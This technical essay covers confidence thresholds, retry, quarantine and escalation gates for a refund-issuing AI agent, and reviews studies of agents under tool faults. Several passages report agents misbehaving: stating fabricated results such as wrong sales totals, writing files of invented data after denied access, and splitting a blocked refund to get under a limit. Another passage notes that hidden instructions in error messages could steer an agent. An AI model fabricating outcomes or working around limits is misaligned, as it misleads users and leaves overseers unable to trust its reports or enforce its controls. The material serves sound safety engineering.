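| Stated confidence | Calls | Right | Share right | Gap | Weight × gap |
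|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 0.00 | 0.1 × 0.00 = 0.000 |
| 85% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 0.10 | 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.030 |
| 97% | 120 | 108 | 90% | 0.07 | 0.6 × 0.07 = 0.042 |

The ECE is 0.072. Only the last row affects what the shop pays out. All 120 of those refunds proceed, and the 12 that are wrong lose the shop $2,400. Reviewing all 120 would have cost $720. The 85% group has a larger gap, but it does no harm because a person reviews those refunds at either 85% or 75%.

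*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that Chow's rule depends only on which side of a threshold the probability lies. If the threshold is 0.80, true probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. The refund gate therefore needs accurate probabilities only around 0.15 and 0.97, and an ECE averaged over all calls can hide a serious error at either point.

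Accuracy near 0.97 is hard to check. If 95% of the refunds in a group are correct, a sample of 100 will still contain three or fewer errors about 26% of the time, and the group will look accurate enough to pay without review.

When probability estimates contain errors, Chow's single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a separate threshold for each class instead. A shop could similarly set one threshold for refunds and another for address changes, fitting each to past results.

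### Calibration does not separate good calls from bad

A perfectly calibrated agent can still be no help in deciding which refunds to check. If it is right on 90% of refunds and states 90% confidence every time, its ECE is zero, but its stated confidence is the same for right and wrong refunds.

The standard measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct call has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The agent that always states 90% scores 0.5, the same as guessing. An agent that stated 60% confidence for every correct refund and 50% for every wrong one would score 1 despite being badly calibrated.

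If ten of 100 refunds are wrong, paying all 100 loses $2,000 under the loss table above. The agent that always states 90% confidence sends every refund to review, which costs $600. An agent that stated 100% for the right refunds and 0% for the wrong ones would lose nothing.

Recalibration can't turn the first agent into the second. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proves that any strictly increasing adjustment to the scores leaves the AUROC unchanged. The adjustment keeps the calls in the same order, so any set of calls that a threshold accepts after the adjustment could also be accepted by a threshold on the original scores.

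Shen tested eleven small open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Gemma3-12B answered 89.2% of the school science questions correctly, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.509. Gemma3-1B answered only 25.5% of the same questions correctly, and recalibration cut its ECE from 0.687 to 0.030. With an AUROC of 0.516, its corrected scores reflected how unreliable the model was overall but hardly helped to identify its right answers.

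The method of adjustment also matters. The common method of temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every score by the same number. That can pull 95% down towards 50% but never below it, so it can't correct a model that always states more than 50% and is right less than half the time. This limit affected temperature scaling in eight of Shen's 22 combinations of model and question set. Platt scaling removes the limit by also adding a constant to the log-odds.

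### Choosing a threshold from past results

If a shop can't express the costs of a review and a wrong payment in the same units, it can instead cap the error rate among the calls that proceed and let through as many as the cap allows. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that the best rule for this goal has the same form as Chow's, accepting cases whose expected loss is below some threshold and rejecting those above it.

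A 3% cap on errors is looser than a 0.97 confidence threshold because the cap applies to the average over all accepted calls, while the threshold applies to each one. Suppose 900 refunds each have a 99% chance of being right and 100 have a 90% chance. Paying all of them gives an expected 19 wrong payments, or 1.9%, which is within the cap. The cost rule would send the 100 weaker ones to review for $600 instead of accepting an expected loss of $2,000 on them. A shop that can estimate the cost of its errors, even roughly, should therefore prefer the cost rule and use a cap as a check on the result.

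To set the threshold under a cap, Shen uses held-out data, meaning cases with known answers that played no part in training the model:

1. Take a possible threshold and find the held-out cases at or above it.
2. Count the errors among them.
3. Calculate the highest true error rate that is still plausible given that count. Shen uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact formula for counts of successes and failures.
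4. Choose the lowest threshold at which this bound is within the cap. If there isn't one, send everything to a person.

The third step makes this a guarantee, and it needs a lot of data. To be 95% confident that the error rate is at most 3%, the shop needs 99 accepted refunds with no errors, or 157 with one error. Trying several thresholds and keeping the best makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so Shen divides the permitted 5% chance of a false guarantee by the number of thresholds tried. With ten thresholds, the shop needs 174 error-free refunds instead of 99.

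Shen had 200 held-out questions for each set. With a cap of 20%, only three of the 22 combinations received a threshold, and with a cap of 10% none did. Qwen2.5-14B was wrong on only 8.2% of the science test questions, but 200 questions were too few to establish that its error rate was below 10%.

The guarantee assumes that future cases are independent draws from the same population as the held-out ones. When Shen applied thresholds chosen on the science questions to questions built around common misconceptions, all five models tested exceeded the 20% cap, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. The models' typical stated confidence stayed high while their accuracy fell, so the old thresholds let through many more wrong answers. Recalibrating on the new questions nearly fixed the problem for Gemma3-12B, which went from 12.6 points over the cap to 0.9. Llama3.1-8B stayed about 30 points over because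 its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

A new model version, a rewritten prompt or a new product line could break the assumption for a refund agent, and so could fraudsters who learn which stories get high confidence scores. The shop would then need fresh held-out cases, including a random sample of the refunds that went through without review, because the escalated cases alone would give it no results for the calls that the guarantee covers.

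### Where one threshold is not enough

Using a fixed threshold means assuming that every call has the same costs, which DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju list among the limits of their model. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes a version of the reject option in which the cost of rejecting varies from case to case, so the threshold varies too. Liu, Yao and Li work through an example with eight types of oil field. One type is worth drilling if the chance of oil is above 40%, while another isn't even worth further study at 61%.

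With a $6 review, the refund threshold would be 0.70 if a wrong payment cost $20, and 0.997 if it cost $2,000. If a wrong payment cost only $5, a review would always cost more than it could save. The control layer can calculate these values for each call, because the probability and the loss table are separate inputs. For the largest refunds, though, the threshold may be unusable, because confirming an error rate of 0.3% or less would take almost 1,000 refunds in a row without an error, and few shops have that many large ones. Sending every large refund to a person is more sensible.

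A threshold also works poorly if the probability can take only a few values. One way to get a probability is to ask the model the same question ten times and count the answers. Ten out of ten shouldn't count as certainty, so an engineer adds a small number *v* to the count for each answer. A unanimous vote that the refund is right then gives

*p* = (10 + *v*) / (10 + 2*v*).

With *v* = 0.3 this is 0.972 and the refund proceeds, but with *v* = 0.5 it is 0.955 and a person has to review it. Nine votes out of ten can never give more than 0.90, which is too low, so whether the shop pays any refund automatically depends on *v*, which most people would regard as a technical detail. Derner proves a similar result for the robot and points out that when votes are nearly always unanimous, the gate becomes a fixed lookup from the model's answer to an action. Derner proposes and tests a remedy, combining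 the vote with finer-grained scores for different kinds of risk.

Finally, a single probability of being right doesn't distinguish a small mistake from a large one. Suppose a refund has a 95% chance of being right and a review costs $6. If the other 5% is the chance that the amount is $20 too high, the expected loss is $1 and the refund should proceed without review. If the 5% is the chance that the money goes to the wrong customer, the expected loss is $10 and the review is cheaper.

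In general, each kind of error gets its own column in the loss table. For each possible outcome, the control layer multiplies the loss in each column by that column's probability and adds up the results, then picks the outcome with the smallest total. Derner's robot has columns for clear, ambiguous, impossible and unsafe instructions. Carrying out an unsafe instruction has a loss of 20, compared with 5 for an ambiguous one and 3 for an impossible one. The robot acts once the probability that the instruction is clear exceeds 2/3 if the only doubt is whether it is possible, or 18/19 if the only doubt is whether it is safe.

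## Theory: choosing between retry, quarantine, escalation and block

The confidence thresholds determine whether the control layer lets a refund proceed, sends it to a person or blocks it. They don't help with a correct refund that can't go out yet because the payments service is down, or with one that may already have gone out. The control layer needs retry and quarantine for those cases. It also needs a way to choose an outcome when a call fails several gates.

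### What each outcome requires

Retry makes sense if the problem may be temporary and the shop can safely send the call again. Outages end, and an agent can reread an order record that has gone out of date, but waiting won't correct a wrong order number. If the control layer stopped the refund before sending it, a later attempt can't pay the customer twice. If an attempt did go out, the shop needs a valid idempotency key or proof that the attempt ended without effect.

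An engineer has to choose an outcome for each rule. A call should be blocked if no later attempt could satisfy the rule, such as a gift card refund at a shop that never refunds gift cards. If the shop pays refunds only once the returned parcel reaches the warehouse, an early refund should wait. If refunds above $500 need a manager's consent, a $600 refund should be escalated to the manager.

When the control layer blocks a call, it should give the agent the reason, or the agent may try variations. For example, after a $100 limit blocks a $180 refund, the agent could propose refunds of $100 and then $80. *Agentao*, a program that runs agents under a set of permissions, answers each denied call with an instruction not to attempt the same action by other means. The model may ignore that instruction, so the limit should apply to the total refunded on the order.

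Escalation helps only if the reviewer has or can get information the gate lacks, or has authority the agent lacks. For example, a support worker who can call the customer can ask which item arrived damaged, but one who sees only the order record and chat that the gate has already checked may add little except delay.

Someone also has to be available to answer the agent's questions. One of Agentao's case studies is a daily digest that a scheduler starts with nobody present. The engineer decides in advance what the run may do, and if the agent hits a denied operation and can't finish, the run ends with a visible failure. The scheduler can then restart the run or alert an operator. A restarted refund agent would need a record of the refunds the first run had already sent.

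Quarantine is for a call whose state is unknown or contradictory, where another attempt could make things worse. For example, the payments service may list no refund while the customer's bank shows one arriving. A reviewer handling an escalated call decides whether the refund is right. A quarantined call may also go to a person, but they have to find out whether the money has already moved, which a manager's approval can't establish even if everyone agrees that the refund is right.

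Quarantine has roots in message queues, which hold requests until a worker program is free to process them. If a worker crashes before confirming it has finished, the queue delivers the message again. A message with a malformed date might crash every worker that picks it up, and the queue could keep delivering this "poison message" forever. Many queues therefore count deliveries and, after a set number, move the message to a dead-letter queue for an engineer to inspect.

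Refunds need a stricter quarantine than an ordinary dead-letter queue. A dead-letter queue usually receives a message after several failed deliveries, but a refund sent without an idempotency key belongs in quarantine after a single timeout. Engineers often clear a dead-letter queue by fixing the fault and resending everything. Doing that with quarantined refunds would repeat every payment that had succeeded, so someone has to check whether each refund went through first. The quarantine also needs an owner and a deadline so that customers aren't left waiting for their money.

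### An order for the checks

If a refund must pass every gate, the order of the gates doesn't affect which refunds go out, provided the facts stay the same while the checks run. The order matters when a refund fails more than one gate, because the first failure determines whether it is retried, quarantined, escalated or blocked. The order also affects how much work the checks take. The order below is based on reasoning rather than experiments.

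| Step | Check | Usual outcome if the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed rules | Block |
| 2 | State of any earlier attempt | Quarantine if it is unknown and a repeat is unsafe; block if the refund has already succeeded |
| 3 | Dependency health | Retry after a wait |
| 4 | Freshness | Retry after a fresh read |
| 5 | Remaining retry budget | Retry later if the shared budget is empty; escalate if this refund has used all its attempts |
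| 6 | Confidence | Escalate or block |

Fixed rules come first because no result from the other gates can change their outcome. If the payments service is down and the item is a gift card, checking health first would make the customer wait through the outage before being refused. Code can also check these rules without contacting another service. Agentao's procedure similarly starts with absolute prohibitions, so a broader permission later in the list can't override them. Rules about facts that can change, such as whether the parcel has arrived, must come after the freshness check.

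The check on an earlier attempt comes before the health check because the service can recover without anyone learning whether the customer has the money. If the health check came first, the agent would keep getting "retry later" until the outage ended, and nobody would start investigating. Opening the quarantine as soon as the timeout happens is even better. Otherwise, a new rule could block the agent's second proposal and close the case before anyone found out whether the first payment went through.

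The health check comes before the freshness check because a fresh read needs a working database. During an outage, trying to reread every order would add load to the database and produce more timeouts. The control layer already holds the circuit breaker's state, so it can check the database's health without a new request.

The freshness check comes before the confidence check because a score based on an old record may no longer apply. If a colleague has cancelled the order since the agent read it, even a 99% confidence score is meaningless. The drawback of checking freshness first is that the record can change again during the later checks. Scoring confidence may take several seconds, and a human review several hours. A version guard can catch these changes when the call is sent, because it stops a write if the record has changed at all since the agent read it. After a long wait for approval,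 the refund should go through all the checks again.

The control layer applies the retry budget after these checks so that only calls that would otherwise be sent count against it. Suppose each refund is allowed three attempts and the breaker is open. If the budget came first, three proposals could use all three attempts without any request reaching the payments service. The control layer still needs a separate limit on proposals, because an agent that keeps getting "retry" might propose the same refund indefinitely.

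Confidence comes last because it is often the least certain check and the one that takes the most computation. Derner's robot gate generates eleven model responses for each decision. At that rate, if 200 of 1,000 refunds fail an earlier check, scoring confidence last would save 2,200 of 11,000 responses. It would also spare people from reviewing refunds that can't go out.

However, if a doubtful refund arrives during an outage, this sequence delays the review until the service recovers, even though a person could do it in the meantime. A shop with long outages and available reviewers might prefer to start the review during the outage.

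### One refund, four outcomes

In the ordinary case, the $180 refund proceeds because the customer bought the item 20 days ago, nobody has tried the refund before, the services are healthy, the order record hasn't changed, and confidence is 98%. Each case below changes only the facts stated.

Suppose 14 of the last 20 calls to the payments service failed and its circuit breaker is open. The refund passes the fixed rules and has no earlier attempt, so dependency health is the first check it fails. The outcome is to retry after the breaker's wait period. Escalation wouldn't help, because a support worker can't repair the payments service, and blocking would deny the customer money they are owed.

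Now suppose the service is healthy, but an earlier attempt at this refund timed out an hour ago, and the shop's software had sent it without an idempotency key. The refund list is empty, but the payments company doesn't state how late a request can still take effect. All the other checks would pass, but a second attempt could pay the customer twice, even with a new key.

The control layer therefore quarantines the refund and holds any other refund on the same order. Staff ask the payments company what happened to the first request. If the company paid the customer, they close the case. If the company confirms that it dropped the request, the control layer can release the refund, this time with a key.

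In another version, nobody has tried the refund before, but the order contains two jackets, one at $180 and one at $140. The customer wrote only that "the jacket" arrived torn. The agent chose the more expensive one with 90% confidence. This is between the 15% and 97% thresholds, so the refund goes to a support worker, who can ask for a photograph.

Finally, suppose the customer bought the item 102 days ago and the shop accepts refund requests for 90 days. The control layer blocks the refund at the first check, and waiting or reading the data again could not change that result. The agent receives the reason and can explain it to the customer. If managers could make exceptions to the 90-day limit, the right outcome would be escalation.

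### The case for scoring signals together

Treating each check as pass or fail discards information. Suppose the freshness gate accepts records up to an hour old and the confidence gate accepts scores of at least 0.97. A refund with a score of 0.975 and a 50-minute-old record passes both. Suppose also that there is a 2% chance that the order has changed in those 50 minutes in a way that makes the refund wrong, and that the confidence score doesn't include this risk. The probability that the refund is right is then about 0.956 (0.975 × 0.98). The expected loss is $8.90, so a $6 review would be cheaper.

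Separate thresholds can also stop calls for little reason. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025) describes a system in which a model estimates the risk of a request and its own uncertainty. If either exceeds its threshold, the request goes to a human security officer. Suppose a shop applied the same rule with thresholds of $500 for the possible loss and 10% for the chance of error. A $20 refund with a 12% chance of error would go to the officer, although the expected loss is only $2.40. A $450 refund with a 9% chance of error would proceed, with an expected loss of $40.50.

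*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and Yan, 2026) instead combines the probability of failure, the consequences, reversibility, ambiguity and the freshness of the evidence. Its control layer calculates a penalty for each of six responses (run the call, verify it first, run it in a sandbox, ask for clarification, seek approval or abstain) and picks the response with the lowest penalty. A simpler gate that ranked calls by failure probability times consequence had a similar harm rate, 5.82%, but sent 45% more actions to people for approval. Removing the control layer's reversibility component raised the harm rate to 15.53%.

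A gate using expected loss alone therefore achieved most of the reduction in harm, and the fuller method's main added benefit was fewer reviews. These results come from simulation, so they are weak evidence about how many reviews a real shop would save.

Scoring signals together seems right for freshness, confidence and refund size, because all three affect the expected loss. But a combined score lets a strong signal make up for a weak one, so it seems wrong for fixed rules. For example, high confidence that a customer wants a refund shouldn't make up for a legal prohibition on paying it.

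The choice is harder when the outcome of an earlier attempt is unknown. Suppose a $20 refund timed out and there is a 5% chance it went through. Sending it again risks $1 on average, while an investigation costs $6. A shop could reasonably accept some double payments of this size, but it should record that decision as an explicit exception with a maximum amount. Otherwise, the gate would repeat payments without anyone having agreed to it.

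### Published sets of outcomes

Agentao chooses between allow, prompt and deny by checking its rules in a fixed order. It starts with the absolute prohibitions, then checks whether the session is read-only, then any denials set for that run, then the rules of the host (the application that contains the agent), and then the rules for the session's general permission level. The first matching host rule decides the outcome. The procedure has no built-in check for earlier attempts, but an engineer could write one, since rules can refer to the state of the run.

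In one Agentao case study, the formal rule denies a support agent's reply to a customer if the agent's confidence is below 0.9, although the accompanying description allows for human review. The model supplies this confidence value as an argument in its own tool call, and models can be badly calibrated, so the rule is weaker than it looks.

Derner's comparison of published gates includes Topal and Ayan's 2026 preprint, *Teleoneutrosophic logic for three-way authorisation of institutional AI agents*, which describes a gate that authorises, escalates or denies a tool call. The gate uses neutrosophic logic, which gives a statement separate scores for truth, falsity and indeterminacy. According to Derner, Topal and Ayan searched for risk thresholds that performed well on a loss measure, then tested them unchanged in a second, synthetic domain. The thresholds therefore reflect the consequences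 of errors, but the gate doesn't act on calibrated probabilities.

Agentao's "prompt" and Topal and Ayan's "escalate" both pass the decision to someone else, so the two sets of outcomes are nearly the same. Neither includes retry or quarantine. With only these outcomes, a shop that doesn't know whether an earlier refund attempt succeeded would have to deny the refund or send it to an approver. If the gate denies it, the customer may remain unpaid with nobody investigating. An approver who can't see that the earlier attempt timed out may approve a second payment.

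Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, start from a different problem. Their system chooses what to do after something has gone wrong, and splits what a simpler system would call a retry into several kinds of repair. It has eight recovery actions: retry, repair, substitute, replan, refresh, escalate, degrade (return a partial result) and terminate. Here are five of the failures in their table:

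| Failure | First actions | When to escalate or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout or unavailable tool | Retry with backoff, use an equivalent tool, or plan around it | Timeouts continue or no substitute exists |
| Invalid arguments | Repair the arguments or generate the call again | The arguments are still invalid |
| Stale or insufficient context | Fetch the data again or use another source | The evidence is still old or insufficient |
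| Contradictory evidence | Check an independent source or ask for clarification | The conflict outlasts the budget |
| Repeated actions without progress | Stop the loop and replan, degrade or escalate | The recovery budget runs out |

When several actions could work, the system prefers cheap local repairs and keeps replanning and escalation for failures that these can't fix.

Babu and Agrawal tested this on 100 synthetic tasks with simulated tools, into which they introduced faults such as timeouts and stale data. To find out whether the benefit came from choosing better actions or merely from trying more often, they gave three methods equal recovery budgets. The figures are the percentages of tasks completed correctly:

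| Method | 1 attempt allowed | 2 attempts | 3 attempts | 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry only | 85.3 | 93.8 | 96.7 | 99.2 |
| Replan everything | 88.2 | 94.3 | 97.8 | 99.3 |
| Match the action to the failure | 94.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 100.0 |

Matching the action to the failure helped most when only one attempt was available. But two plain retries did almost as well as one matched action. Diagnosing the failure therefore matters most when extra attempts are costly or dangerous, as they are with refunds but usually not with order lookups.

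The benefit of matching the action to the fault also depended on the type of fault. In runs with at least one fault, matching raised success from 73.1% with retries alone to 100% on stale data, and from 62.9% to 79.3% on timeouts. This fits the idea that a retry helps only when the cause of the fault may pass, since resending a request does not update old data.

The benchmark's tools looked up information and did calculations, so repeating a call after a timeout did no harm. The advice to retry timeouts first therefore can't be applied directly to refunds. Babu and Agrawal call for idempotency checks, and possibly human confirmation, when a tool has irreversible effects. They wrote both the tasks and the recovery policy, which may have favoured their method. When a live model chose the tools on a smaller set of 15 tasks, all three methods completed every run.

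### How false blocks add up

Each extra gate gives a good call another chance to be stopped. Suppose there are five gates, each of which wrongly stops 2% of good calls, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one of them stops a given good call is

1 − 0.98⁵ = 0.096,

or 9.6%. For a task with 20 good calls, the chance that the gates stop at least one is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.867,

or about 87%. To keep that figure at 10%, each gate could wrongly stop only about one good call in 950.

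The gates may not err independently. If all five always made their mistakes on the same calls, they would stop 2% of good calls and affect 33% of 20-call tasks, compared with 10% and 88% if their mistakes never overlapped. The independent case is therefore close to the worst one, and a team should measure the combined rate on real traffic instead of multiplying rates from separate tests.

A task affected by a false alarm hasn't necessarily failed. A false alarm from the freshness gate may only lead to one more read of the order, while one that leads to a block costs the shop an estimated $40. A single false-block rate for the whole control layer hides that difference, so it makes sense to count false stops separately for each outcome.

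The number of checked calls matters as much as the number of gates. If three of the 20 calls are writes and the control layer applies the five gates only to those, the share of affected tasks falls from 87% to 26%.

Each gate catches only some kinds of error. A freshness gate can catch a refund based on outdated order data, but not one sent to a mistyped account number. It also checks every good call and may stop some of them. A gate is therefore worth adding only if it prevents more harm by catching errors than it causes by stopping good calls.

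### When a gate itself fails

A gate can itself crash or time out, so an engineer has to decide in advance whether calls then go through (fail-open) or stop (fail-closed). Agentao fails closed for malformed calls, unknown tools and calls where the agent's authority is unclear, but its published procedure allows a call that matches no rule unless the tool's own settings require confirmation. If an engineer forgets both the rule and the setting, the call runs. The work has no quantitative evaluation, so it doesn't measure how many good calls the strict parts stop.

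Suppose that 2% of proposed refunds are wrong and the gate that would catch them is down. If a wrong refund costs the shop $200 and blocking a valid one costs $40, failing open (letting every refund through) costs an average of $4 per refund (0.02 × $200), while blocking them all costs $39.20 (0.98 × $40). At these costs, failing open is cheaper than blocking unless more than one refund in six is wrong. But failing closed can also mean holding refunds until the gate recovers. If the delay costs $2 per refund, holding is cheaper than failing open whenever more than 1% of refunds are wrong.

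These calculations assume that the mix of refunds stays the same while the gate is down. But a fraudster who can overload the gate can make it fail and then send as many false claims as possible. A gate that protects against deliberate abuse should therefore fail closed, even if failing open would lose less on average with ordinary traffic.

Failing closed also makes the agent depend on every gate. If five gates each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, all five work at once about 99.5% of the time, so the agent would be unable to act for about 3.6 hours in a 30-day month.

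A shop can decide separately for each gate what happens when that gate fails. If the circuit breaker's records disappear, refunds with idempotency keys can still go out, because the main risk is a failed request that the shop can safely repeat. If the retry counter fails, the control layer can allow first attempts and hold retries. If it can't read the log of earlier attempts, it can't distinguish first attempts from retries, so it should hold any refund it can't match to its original key.

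If the confidence gate fails, sending every refund to human reviewers works only while they can keep up. If 100 refunds arrive each hour and the reviewers can handle 20, the queue grows by 80 an hour. The shop could instead let refunds below a small fixed amount proceed, send the largest to the reviewers and hold the rest until the gate works again.

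## Experiments with failing tools and repeated calls

Retrying a failed call helps only if the fault can clear without anyone fixing it, so an engineer setting a retry limit needs to know how many tool faults do. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, estimated this from public bug reports. They gathered 57,240 discussion threads, made up of bug reports and proposed code changes, from 1,774 open-source projects that provide tools through MCP. They then used GPT-4o to label each thread. About three-quarters described no failure, and 13,824 described one that the model could classify:

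| Type of fault | Behaviour | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | Recurs on every call until someone fixes it | 91.3% |
| Intermittent | Comes and goes in bursts | 8.0% |
| Transient | Clears quickly without a fix | 0.75% |

If failed calls followed this mix, blindly retrying 1,000 of them once each would add 1,000 calls and recover at most 87. Calculations that favour retries are based on a different assumption, that each attempt fails independently.

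However, permanent faults are overrepresented in bug reports. If a refund fails once and goes through a second later, hardly anyone files a report, and maintainers can do little about a fault they can't reproduce. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge this bias and treat their mix of faults as a stress test. The bias could be large. If people reported transient faults a hundredth as often as other faults, the 104 transient reports would represent 10,400 faults, and the true mix would be 52% permanent and 43% transient.

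The reports also count bugs rather than calls, and one bug may have broken one call or many. A shop can get a more useful figure from its own logs by counting how often a second attempt at a failed order lookup succeeds.

In the same data, about 71% of the classified faults returned an explicit error and 10% were delays or missing replies. In the other 19%, the tool returned wrong or malformed data as if the call had worked, so a health check such as a circuit breaker that counts errors would record those calls as successes. Checking each reply against the tool's declared format could catch the malformed data, which made up 4% of all the classified faults.

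### Agents whose tools stay broken

Iannillo and colleagues then built MCP-Injector, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and inserts faults drawn from this mix. They tested two sizes of the open model gpt-oss (20 billion and 120 billion parameters) in three agent programs on 25 tasks. They ran each combination three times under each of three conditions, two of them without faults, for a total of 1,350 runs.

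Another model graded the runs from 0 to 10. Faults cut the average score for task completion from 8.08 to 3.23, yet the agents still finished 88% to 97% of the runs with faults, depending on the model and program. The faults therefore mostly lowered the quality of the answers, and a company that only checked whether its agents finished would miss this.

The larger model was not detectably better at handling faults. It kept about the same share of its fault-free score as the smaller model and finished slightly fewer of the runs with faults (91.1% against 95.6%), a difference that could be due to chance. The estimates are too uncertain to rule out a modest benefit from size, and both models are much weaker than the strongest ones of late 2026.

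In most of the runs behind the fall in scores, a permanent fault began with the first tool call and affected every later call to any tool, so an agent that switched tools met the same fault again. This resembles a total outage more than the loss of one payments service. Only 9 of the 1,905 faults that MCP-Injector inserted were transient or intermittent, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about whether agents recover from brief faults.

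Of the 1,302 failed calls, 57% were followed by a call to a different tool, 21% by another call to the same tool, and 22% by the agent finishing without another call. These averages mostly reflect one of the three programs, which made more than three times as many calls per run as either of the others. That program drew up a new plan after each round and switched tools after 68% of failures. Agents built with LangChain's and OpenAI's software switched after only 33% of failures, and finished without another call after 44% and 49%, respectively.

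In 38 of the 450 runs with faults, the agent called the same failing tool at least three times in a row, and in one run it did so 12 times. The reasoning recorded by one program suggests that this happened because the model usually assumed its arguments were wrong, changed them slightly and tried again. None of the examined records showed it working out whether the fault was permanent. A retry counter that looks only for identical calls would miss many of these attempts, but one that also counts failures per tool would catch them.

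### Invented results

An agent that gives up on a tool may still give the user an answer. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested four models on 30 tasks that used real files, small databases and a local web server. They introduced nine kinds of fault and compared each final answer with the known correct one. Here are the results of the 2,100 runs with faults:

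| Model | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

"Fabricated" covers any wrong or unsupported answer that the agent stated as fact. In one run, the tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. "Fabricated" is a harsh word for failing to notice missing rows, but the wrong total has the same effect on whoever uses it as an invented one would.

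Agents fabricated in 38.3% of runs when they received incomplete data, compared with 15.3% when they were denied permission to read a file. After a denial, they admitted failure 78.1% of the time. To test whether the returned data caused this difference, Kaynar and colleagues kept the tasks and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after partial data and 16.0% after a plain denial, which is good evidence that plausible but incomplete data cause much of the fabrication.

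When a lasting fault produced a visible error, agents that retried the call at most once fabricated in 20.7% of runs, compared with 7.0% for agents that retried at least three times. This difference is not a good reason to raise the retry limit, because the agents that retried at least three times were also correct only 10.9% of the time, compared with 45.1% for those that retried at most once. They had probably met faults that were more obvious and harder to get around.

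A monitor helped more. It combined a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with code that checked whether the figures in the agent's answer appeared in the tool results or followed from them. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. But with incomplete data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, because a total calculated from half the rows still matches the rows the agent received. Telling the agents never to invent values reduced fabrication to 13.7% overall but didn't help with incomplete data.

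A refund agent can face the same problem when an order lookup returns only two of the three items in an order. The lookup counts as a success, so the health gate allows the next call, and the agent may refund the wrong amount. If the order service also returned the total number of items in the order, code could reject the incomplete reply before the agent used it.

### How the error reaches the model

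When a call fails or a gate stops it, the agent has to decide whether to retry, change the call or give up. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, found that this choice depends heavily on where in the conversation the error appears. Across their studies they tested 13 open models with between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. In the first study, the tools only looked up information, such as flight times, and each model met the same errors in several forms. The advice was one sentence, which for a temporary error said that a retry should work. The table gives the share of temporary errors after which five of the models repeated the call, as they should have:

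| Model | Error left in the tool result | Advice added to the tool result | Error and advice moved to the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 8% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12% | 23% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 43% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 98% | 100% |

The version in the last column also deleted the failed call from the conversation, which made Llama models less likely to stop when an error could not be fixed. Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped 95% of the time with the original conversation but only 2% of the time with the failed call deleted. It stopped every time when Woo and colleagues kept the failed call and put the error and advice in a new user message after it. This format worked best overall, although a few models did slightly better with the failed call deleted.

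They then built software that recognised errors from their wording and added the message automatically. On explicit errors in ToolMaze, a public set of tasks with faulty tools, it raised the pass rate by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7–8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32–70 billion. It made no measurable difference on a second set of tasks. Part of the difficulty was recognising the errors, since the software gave the right advice for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors. A version that was given the type of each fault raised the pass rate by a further 17 to 19 points.

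This is encouraging for a control layer, which often has the reason a call didn't run. If the payments service's circuit breaker is open, the layer can tell the agent when to try again without interpreting an error message. The added message may also make agents report failures more honestly. In a small test, a coding agent's data service refused access. With the added message, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without it, the agent reported the problem in 7 of 12 runs and wrote a file of invented results in 5.

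The software treats many timeouts as temporary errors and sends the model a message saying that a retry should succeed, which would be dangerous advice after a refund timed out. Woo and colleagues say that this advice should go only with calls that are safe to repeat. They also point out that copying an error into a user message gives its text more authority, which an attacker could exploit by hiding instructions in the error. A control layer that writes its own fixed messages would avoid most of that risk.

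### Repeating a write that may have worked

If a refund times out, the obvious precaution is to look for it before sending it again. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested this in 300 runs of Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. In half the runs the agent retried directly after an error. In the others, software first checked whether the action had already happened and retried only if it hadn't. One task was to activate a customer's account and send one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. At the highest of three fault levels, the results were:

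| Task | Measure | Direct retry | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activate a customer | Runs with a duplicate | 72% | 20% |
| Activate a customer | Task completed | 64% | 100% |
| Record an invoice | Runs with a duplicate | 76% | 20% |
| Record an invoice | Task completed | 96% | 100% |

The comparison favors the checking software because the direct-retry agent was told not to check and to leave out idempotency keys, while the other version used both. The 72% duplicate rate is therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary agent would do. The completion figures also don't show whether a run avoided duplicates, since all 25 checked runs on the customer task counted as complete although five contained one.

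A smaller comparison suggests that most of the benefit came from the check. A version that checked but never retried completed about 80% of tasks, with duplicates in 20% of runs. The full version completed about 72%, with duplicates in 28%. These differences are too small to show that retrying did harm.

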